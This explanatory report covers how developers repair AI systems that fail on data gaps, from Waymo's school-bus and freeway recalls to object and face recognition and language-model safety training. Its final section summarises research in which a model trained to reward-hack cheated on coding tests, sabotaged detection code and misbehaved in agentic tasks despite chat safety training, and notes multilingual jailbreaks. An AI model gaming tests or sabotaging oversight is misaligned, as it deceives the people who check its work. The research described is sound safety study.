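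A broadcast "go" doesn't depend on the lamp's colour, so it closes the bluish-lamp gap completely wherever it is available. But SIP-adus counted only 93 junctions with roadside units in early 2020, and Kanazawa University describes the cost of installing them widely as huge. SIP-adus has also tested sending the information over mobile networks, which would not require a radio unit at every junction. The idea remains popular with Japanese carmakers. *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota demonstrated systems linking cars with road infrastructure in October 2026.

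The developer still has to decide what the car does when the camera and the radio give different signals. If it moves only when both report "go", it will still stop at bluish lamps because of the camera's gap. To benefit from the radio, the car must accept the broadcast when the camera detects nothing, and still stop when the camera reports red.

### Driving in fewer places

Narrowing the operating domain is the fastest repair because it requires no new training. The developer can exclude a country, a road type, a time of day or particular junctions. Waymo, for example, took its cars off freeways. This keeps the system away from inputs it handles badly but doesn't improve it.

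This works only if the car can tell where the boundary is. It can easily check whether it is in Hiroshima or whether a junction is on a list. But a car that can't detect turquoise lamps can't follow the limit "no turquoise lamps" unless someone has marked the lamps on its map.

Excluding a small share of junctions can also affect many trips. If a company excludes 5% of junctions at random and a typical trip passes through ten, only about 60% of trips (0.95^10) avoid every excluded junction. The rest need a detour or a human driver.

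### A worked choice for the bluish lamp

The detector from the altered-image test recognised 97% of ordinary green lamps but would recognise only about 91.2% of the lamps in Osaka. A bluish lamp means the same as an ordinary green one, so the label "green" is correct and the driving rules need not change. Reweighting would not help because the training set has no green lamps above 170 degrees. Narrowing the domain would mean mapping every bluish lamp, and they are scattered across the city. Too few junctions have radio units to rely on those instead.

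That leaves synthetic and real examples, and the developer should use both:

1. Copy a share of the labelled green lamps and shift their hues to between 170 and 195 degrees, along with the glow around them. Leave the red and yellow lamps and the shop signs alone.
2. Drive in Osaka with a human at the wheel and film real lamps. At 40 signals an hour, with one in ten near 190 degrees, 50 hours of driving yields about 200 of the bluest kind.
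3. Put half of those in the training set and keep the other half, from different streets, for testing.
4. Retrain, starting from a broadly trained model if the team already uses one.

Editing images takes perhaps a few days and produces thousands of examples. Real images are few, but they capture the effects of the actual lenses and the camera's colour processing, which the editing may get wrong. If recognition rose to 96% at 180 degrees and 94% at 190, the figure for Osaka would be 0.7 × 96% + 0.2 × 96% + 0.1 × 94% = 95.8%. A safety driver should stay in the car until the real test images confirm such a gain.

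### A worked choice for an arrow beside a red light

Suppose the same car stops at a red light with a green right arrow and blocks the turning lane. Collecting Japanese images won't fix this if the only labels are "red", "yellow" and "green", because people will label these signals "red". Training on 10,000 more of them will make the network classify them as red more reliably, and the car will still stop.

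The labels have to record the arrow separately, and the software that decides what to do has to use it:

| Signal in Japan | Old label | New label | What a car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alone | red | red, no arrow | wait |
| Red with a green right arrow | red | red, green right arrow | turn right |
| Red with a yellow right arrow | red | red, yellow right arrow | wait, because the arrow is for streetcars |

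The repair needs both new labels and new rules. If the driving software contains the instruction "stop if any relevant lamp is red", it will stop even when the network reports the arrow perfectly. Without new labels, the software never receives the arrow, so new rules don't help.

Relabelling 5,000 Japanese signals at ten seconds each takes about 14 hours, and an engineer can write the rules in much less time. Testing is likely to take longest, since the car must recognise the arrow from a distance and match it to its own lane and route. In the meantime, the company can use a map to find junctions with arrows and plan routes that avoid right turns there.

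A system like Wayve's, which learns to drive from recordings of human drivers, needs fewer hand-written rules. Footage of drivers turning when the arrow is lit contains both the signal and the correct response. But the system also needs information about which country it is in, because the same yellow arrow requires different responses in Japan and the United States.

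## Checking that a repair worked

A repaired system usually does well on the examples that went into the repair, but that is weak evidence about the next unfamiliar lamp. A developer can get better evidence in five steps:

1. Decide in advance what will count as failure and what the company will do if it happens.
2. Test the system on fresh examples of the gap that played no part in the repair.
3. Test nearby variations.
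4. Rerun the old tests and look for new errors.
5. Release the new version in stages, and count failures at each stage.

### How many trials a test needs

In the Osaka example, the developer kept about 100 of the bluest lamps for testing. If the retrained detector recognises 94 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true recognition rate is about 88% to 97%. That is clearly better than the 60% before the repair, but the true rate could still be nine percentage points below the rate for ordinary green lamps.

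Failures that could injure someone need larger tests, because the acceptable rate is much lower. With no failures in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three. A developer can also allow a few failures and run more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
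| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The smallest test would reject about a quarter of repairs that had cut the failure rate to 0.1%, so the extra trials are worth running if the developer has the resources.

The developer should set these numbers before starting. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and the developer makes ten changes that don't help. If the developer runs a new 299-trial test after each change, the system has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

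The trials also have to be independent, so 300 video frames of the same school bus count as roughly one trial.

### Looking for new errors

A repair can replace one error with another. After training on lamps with hues up to 195 degrees, the detector may start to label bluish shop signs as green lights. A car that used to stop unnecessarily might then go when it should stop. The developer therefore has to test the detector on shop signs as well as lamps, and on hues just beyond those in the new training images.

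A repair can introduce new errors even when the score on the old tests stays the same. If the old and new versions each label 9,800 of 10,000 images correctly, the new one may have fixed 50 errors and introduced 50 others. Comparing the two versions image by image reveals the new errors. Someone can then check how serious they are, since five red lights mistaken for green matter more than 45 missed distant lamps.

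Releasing the new software in stages catches some of what these tests miss. The company can first run it on recordings of past failures, then on cars with safety drivers, then on a few driverless cars. If the software stops where the recorded car kept going, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car would encounter, so that part of the test needs a simulator or a real road.

Small releases are safer but take longer to produce evidence. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If each car meets one stopped bus per school day, 200 cars would need 15 school days and 20 cars would need 150. If the true rate were 1%, 3,000 encounters would include about 30 illegal passes, so the company has good reason to keep safety drivers in the cars at first.

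### Waymo and school buses, September 2025 to November 2026

Waymo's attempt to stop its robotaxis from passing school buses is an unusually well-documented repair. While children get on or off an American school bus, its red lights flash and an arm with a stop sign swings out. Every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a bus showing these signals on a two-lane road without a median (Education Week, 2026).

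On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because the fleet drove about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

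Waymo had also noticed a rise in such events. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its engineers found a cause in October and developed a software change. The company installed it on its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all 519 of its buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that a district memo of 20 November listed five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some cars didn't get the update until 17 November, so those five violations don't prove that it failed. But Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) reports at least three violations in Austin after Waymo had installed the update.

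The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, but Waymo declined. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) cited 19 incidents that the district had listed.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles but added no new repair, because the remedy was the November update. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The company had announced the recall a few days earlier, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

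In early December, the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. The company described collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" in a statement to FOX 7 Austin, reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed the session.

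Seven buses can be a useful addition to a training set, but they make a very small test. Even if the cars had behaved correctly around all seven, the failure rate across other kinds of bus could have been as high as 35%. A parking lot also lacks the traffic, side streets and bus stops where the violations occurred.

By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations, up from 19 in its November letter. Violations may have become less frequent over this period, which included the winter holiday, but they had not stopped.

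In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the November 2025 update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

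Most incidents came after the update, but the period after it was much longer, so the incident rate may still have fallen. With invented numbers, 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update and 30 in the 50 weeks after it would put 60% of them after the update, even though the weekly rate fell by 73%. That would be a real improvement, but it would still be a failure if the company had promised that its cars would always stop.

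A proper comparison needs the number of buses the cars encountered in each period. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, NHTSA asked for the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, the measures and criteria Waymo used to assess safety, and the date and reason for every relevant design change. A developer would need much the same records to judge its own repair.

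Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holiday, and a car that passes a bus that has no camera may never receive a citation.

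### Why the cars kept passing buses

Waymo attributes the original fault to a software change rather than to missing training data. Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, so the car moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The repair gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

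Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this does not match the videos. Many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. Those that stopped and then drove on generally did not move in a way that would have made room for the bus, and a bus loading children isn't about to move anyway.

Both accounts could be partly right if the cars had more than one fault. The update may have corrected the fault that Waymo described while the cars kept passing buses illegally for other reasons. A test that checked only for that fault would then miss the remaining violations. A developer should therefore count every illegal pass as a failure, whatever its cause.

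The immediate cause of one later incident was different: a remote assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

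The car was right to ask for help when it was unsure, but the remote help did not meet one of Koopman's conditions, that assistants rarely make mistakes. With more training images, the car might not have needed to ask. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the car stopped until the bus has retracted its arms, whatever the assistant answers. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

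Koopman also conjectures that the problem appeared because Waymo had moved towards end-to-end learning, in which one large network does the driving, as in Wayve's system. Koopman expects such systems to do better in ordinary driving but to be harder to correct in edge cases.

The reasoning behind this is plausible. In a system with separate parts, an engineer can add the rule "stay stopped while the stop arm is out", and the rule will work whenever the detector reports the arm. An end-to-end network has nowhere to add such a rule, so engineers have to add examples and retrain, which changes numbers that the network also uses for everything else. The new examples may be too few to change its behaviour reliably, or may disrupt something that worked before.

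But the evidence that this happened at Waymo is weak. Koopman calls the link speculation and notes that the company has been unclear about its software. The fault appeared with a new release, which fits, but any large software change could introduce a fault. The recall filing describes predicting other vehicles' behaviour and deciding to get out of the way as two steps. That sounds more like a system with separate parts than a single network, although a large network can have separate stages too.

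Wayve's results in the United States also suggest that end-to-end networks can learn new rules from examples. But those were gains in average performance, and Koopman's conjecture is about rare failures.

Missing data may still have contributed. The December session on light patterns suggests that Waymo thought recognition of the lights was worth improving, and the car's query in January suggests that it could not identify them confidently, but neither shows that the training set lacked such buses. To check, Waymo's engineers could run the recorded encounters through the software from before August 2025, the August release and the repaired version. A data gap would be more likely if the detector missed the lights in all three, but if it detected them every time, the fault would have to be in a later step.

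### The freeway recalls of 2026

Waymo made a second series of repairs in 2026, after its cars entered freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

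Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Only the second problem could be a training-data gap. The remedy addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

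More incidents followed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped while police directed traffic by hand.

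| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, school buses | 3,067 | Software update, already installed |
| June 2026, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, followed by a return to freeways |
| November 2026, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a repair |
| November 2026, police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, already installed |

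The first two vehicle counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, and the last two come from an article by Rivers that draws on the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls. That is the number in the June filing, so the report may have repeated an old figure.

The June and November freeway recalls concern closely related situations. A closed lane may be marked by signs at a ramp, a row of cones or a police car, and in each case the car has to treat an otherwise normal road as closed. A repair tested mainly on the cones and signs from earlier incidents could easily fail on another arrangement, so it needs to be tested on similar closures too. The documents don't show which variations Waymo tested before its cars returned to the freeway in June.

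The June repair may have had some effect despite the autumn incidents, but judging that would again require knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered. Even so, 11 entries in less than six weeks were too many for Waymo to continue. A company that sets its failure limit in advance can withdraw after the first few failures.

Police hand signals are a different problem, because an officer's gesture can override a green light. Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light* (2019) describes a company video, released years earlier, of a van that stopped at a junction with a broken signal and followed an officer's hand movements. One successful drive could happen at almost any failure rate, and Waymo's software has changed a lot since then. The ability may have got worse, or it may never have been reliable.

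### The overall safety record

None of these recalls shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Citing its own comparisons, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers, and it has also claimed 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

The violations were rare relative to the distance driven. The 12 citations in the December filing fall within about nine weeks of the new software's wide release. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles, although many school buses have no camera to record a violation. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour in that filing, and none from the closed-lane incidents. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

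Human drivers also pass school buses illegally an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to Education Week. Koopman compares Waymo's rate in Austin, 12 violations per 100 cars (24 among about 200 cars), with roughly 1 per 100 human drivers. This overstates the difference if robotaxis spend more of the day on the road than private cars. If each robotaxi drove five times as far as a private car, Waymo's rate per mile would be about 2.4 times the human rate.

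Austin police also reported that about 98% of drivers who received one school-bus ticket did not receive a second that term. Koopman takes this as a sign that people learn from a ticket and Waymo's cars do not. But if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a term, few ticketed drivers would get a second even if they had learned nothing. Violations in the district fell from 10,000–12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after it installed the cameras, which is better evidence that enforcement works.

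Koopman's main objection, which does not depend on these figures, is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, not just on average. In Koopman's view, Waymo should have excluded school buses from its operating domain until it could show this for them, for example by avoiding published bus stops when buses were due.

If Waymo's crash figures are right, suspending the whole service for eight hours of every school day could cause more injuries than it prevents, because passengers who can't get a robotaxi will travel some other way, often with a human driver. This argument is weaker against avoiding particular streets for a few minutes, which would cancel few trips. It is also weaker if the crash figures come mainly from older software. Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its first 100 million miles with different versions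 of its software, so those miles are only partial evidence of how safe the current version is.

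## The same problem with household objects, faces and language models

Waymo's recalls cover a few thousand cars in one country, but people almost everywhere use software that recognises objects and faces or answers questions. Many of them have homes, faces or languages that are rare in the software's training data. Researchers have studied gaps in all three kinds of software long enough to compare the fixes.

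### Soap in Nepal

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on photos of household items. Five were cloud services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a network trained only on public data. The photos came from Dollar Street, a collection from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each household's income. The researchers dropped abstract labels such as "most loved item", which left 117 kinds of object.

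An output counted as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500, and all six systems showed this pattern. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher on photos from the United States than on photos from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

In one example, all six systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food. For soap in a British home, their labels included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser". The systems may have used the surroundings as a clue, which would be a shortcut like the top-lamp rule. DeVries and colleagues describe a similar case with toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

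To look for a cause, DeVries and colleagues mapped the images in three popular training collections whose locations they could find. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia had far fewer images than their populations would suggest. Collectors had also built many collections by searching for photos with a list of English words. When DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for the same words in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. These gaps are a plausible cause, but the cloud companies' training data are private, so nobody outside the companies could check directly.

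Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels objects by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot for keeping things cool. This resembles a rule gap, because two similar pots can have different labels.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares the features of Dollar Street objects in poorer and richer homes. It lists seven kinds of object that differ especially sharply, with texture among the main differences for ceilings, nappies, floors and sofas. Radios differ in colour, shape and type, and kitchen sinks in shape, pose and background. A developer could list such attributes for one object, as in the traffic-light example, but each of the others would need its own list.

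Better models alone did not solve the problem. *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 100 models on two worldwide collections of household photos. Accuracy differed between regions by 7 to 20 percentage points, even for CLIP models. This regional gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

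The difference between regions can grow even when accuracy improves in both. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 85% in Europe and from 55% to 68% in Africa (invented numbers), the difference would grow from 5 points to 17.

Adding suitable data looked more promising. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative images, and the regional difference fell by over two-thirds. Models are now much stronger than they were in 2023, so the same test could give a different result.

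### A balanced test set for faces

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. This task differs from face recognition, which checks whether two photos show the same person. They first examined two existing test sets. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of the other set. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

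They then built a more balanced test set from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". Each combination of skin group and sex made up between 21% and 30% of the test set, which was large enough to score separately.

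The errors in 2017 were very uneven:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. If each group kept the same error rate but made up the same share of the test set as it does in IJB-A, IBM's overall error would be about 5.1% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's about 2.2% instead of 6.3%. The actual scores on IJB-A would differ, because its photos vary more in pose and lighting. But the calculation shows how a test set can hide a gap even when it contains some examples of the affected group.

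Poor photos could have caused some of the errors, since default camera settings often expose lighter skin better. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the photos from South Africa, which were consistent in quality and included many lighter-skinned and many darker-skinned people. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these photos and nobody else, so photo quality probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

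The gap in the software's training is harder to identify. The companies did not describe their training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were also rare in training. A developer who only darkened the skin in existing photos might therefore miss part of the gap.

The test set also had a gap, because it covered only African and European parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru tested Face++, a Chinese system, partly because earlier research had found that face-recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where they were developed. Without any Asian countries in the test set, they could not test whether Face++ did better on Asian faces.

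### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 without identifying the companies in the paper. The version published in February 2018 named them. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit.

The error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error by 5.7 to 8.3. The difference between the groups with the highest and lowest error fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Microsoft improved by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

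The researchers had not given the companies the test set, so the companies could not train on it. But the photos came from public websites and the paper named the six parliaments, so a company could have collected very similar photos. Photos of people from other African countries, taken with ordinary phones, would be a stronger test of the repair.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from two companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, a smaller company. The companies named in the first audit had similar rates a year earlier, which suggests that publicity helped prompt them to improve. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved too.

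The gap was easy to measure because the companies sold their software as an online service. Anyone could submit a photo and compare the output with a known answer, without access to the network or its training data. Naming several competitors in one table also gave each company a reason to reduce its errors, since customers could choose the one with the lowest error. DeVries and colleagues also tested six public services but mostly reported an average across them, so no company had a published score to improve.

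### Fewer errors in face recognition, but large ratios

The US standards institute, NIST, runs its own tests of face recognition software. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The report separates false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photos of one person, from false positives, in which it matches photos of two different people. A false negative may only mean that someone has to try again to unlock a phone, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

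NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares groups by setting one threshold for each algorithm, so that about one in 33,000 comparisons between different people produces a false positive overall. It then measures the false positive rate within each group. False negatives depend strongly on image quality, and poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can raise them. False positives vary between groups even in excellent photos, and NIST lists a shortage of training images of a group as one possible cause.

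Overall accuracy has improved quickly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the error rate on one of NIST's tests fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. But in NIST's data from March 2025, the false-positive rate for the ten best systems was still about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and about 4.6 times as high for women as for men. In the most accurate system, it was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

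The largest ratios are the least certain, because they divide one small, noisy rate by another. Mislabelled photos can also look like false matches, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. The chief scientist of a face-recognition company told the Federation that the company finds a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. The company benefits from reporting a low figure, but its customers' photos and settings may also differ from NIST's.

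The problem persists. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from June 2026, gives NIST results for an algorithm tested on men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched pairs of different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

The difference matters more when the software searches a database. If it compared each man's photo with photos of 1,000 other men of the same age and country, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 4% for the Polish man and 48% for the Ghanaian man. A stricter threshold would lower both figures but make the software miss more correct matches.

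Companies have made uneven progress. The Federation compared false-positive ratios by region, sex and age for eight companies that had submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three ratios over time, SenseTime's ratios grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. Large reductions are therefore possible, but higher accuracy doesn't automatically produce them.

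Balancing the training data takes more than including equal numbers of faces from each group. One collection, BUPT-Balancedface, has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Indian and Asian faces consistently appear larger in the images. Some experiments have also found unequal results across groups after training on balanced data. But systems from East Asia have done better on East Asian faces and Western systems on Caucasian ones, which is hard to explain without differences in training data.

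Even perfectly balanced training data would not prevent every harm. By March 2026, the Federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face-recognition matches. Many involved blurred or partly hidden faces, and police who did not make basic checks.

### Safety training for one kind of situation

For a language model, the missing variation can be a type of task. After training the model on a vast amount of text, developers give it safety training, which rewards responses such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting a mistake. If all the safety prompts resemble chat messages, the training leaves out agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files and run programs.

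MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) studied this gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as making a program appear to pass its tests. The experiment had four steps:

1. Give a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through invented documents or instructions.
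2. Train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because cheating could earn the reward.
3. Test it for other kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Give it safety training on ordinary chat-like prompts, then test it again.

The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

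After chat-like safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested only chats would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem. In the earlier error formula, the share of unseen kinds was zero in the chat tests but not in actual use.

Three changes helped: preventing the cheating, including more varied situations in the safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The third largely stopped the cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. More varied safety training is the closest equivalent to filming traffic lights in another country.

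The researchers deliberately created the conditions for cheating, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often ordinary models sabotage work. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the details of training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, report some of the same effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and have released their models and code for others to test. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do so in unfamiliar tasks without becoming more broadly misaligned.

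One difference is that the second experiment used only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, while Anthropic's also used invented documents. The second experiment's result casts doubt on whether cheating generally leads to other misbehaviour. It doesn't contradict the separate finding that safety training on chats can fail to carry over to agentic tasks.

In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic states that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company found no single cause, but it did find that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time. It offers updated training environments as a likely explanation, with some supporting evidence. Several things change from one model to the next, so this is weaker evidence than comparing two models that differ only in whether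 they were trained in the new environments.

Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour. One is a security exercise with a configuration mistake that leaves no solution within the permitted scope, so the model must either stop and report the problem or break the rules. A test set with only solvable exercises would never present that choice. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

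### Safety training mostly in English

Training data can also have too little text in some languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the safety of two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, in several languages. Harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little text available for training as in languages with plenty. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on safety examples they had generated in many languages, which substantially reduced its harmful answers.

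Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) had less success in *The Language Barrier*. Safety training in well-represented languages improved their models' behaviour, but training in poorly represented ones helped little. They suggest that the limit lies in pretraining. A model pretrained on very little text in a language may not understand a request well enough to recognise it as harmful, and a few thousand safety examples can't make up for the missing text.

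Both studies used models that are now old, so their figures are weak evidence about today's models. The disagreement still matters for choosing a fix. Before paying for thousands of safety examples in a language, a developer should check how well the model understands ordinary questions in it.

### How these gaps compare with traffic lights

| Gap | Who noticed it | Could someone have listed it beforehand? | Did added data close it? |
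|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign traffic lights | Engineers and local drivers | Yes, mostly from published rules | Often for appearance, but rule gaps also need new labels or rules |
| Household objects | Researchers at Facebook | Countries and incomes, but not every form of every object | It greatly reduced the gap in early experiments |
| Faces | Researchers outside the companies tested | Sex, age and skin type, but not every relevant facial feature | Nearly, for labelling sex at two companies, but not for face recognition |
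| Safety training | Researchers at a developer, and later real incidents | Broad kinds of situation, but not every situation | It helped in experiments, with less certain results in released models |

The people who noticed a gap were often not those it affected most. A driver stuck behind a car that won't move at a green light can see that something is wrong, but someone whose phone labels soap as food may assume that the phone is bad at recognising things, because they can't compare its results with those from richer homes. Researchers can show that the errors follow a pattern only by testing the system across many groups.

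Traffic light variations are the easiest of the four to list because governments publish the rules, but there is no published list of every object people use as a soap dish or every situation in which an AI agent might cheat. For those, a developer can list broad categories such as income, language or type of task, sample within each, and expect to find variations they hadn't listed.

Added data helped most when the developer knew which examples were missing and could label them correctly. Microsoft could collect more photos of darker-skinned women, and the correct label for each was usually clear. An agentic task is harder to label, because a reviewer may have to read hundreds of steps to tell whether the model cheated. If the reviewer misses the cheating and rewards it, adding more of these tasks can make the model cheat more.
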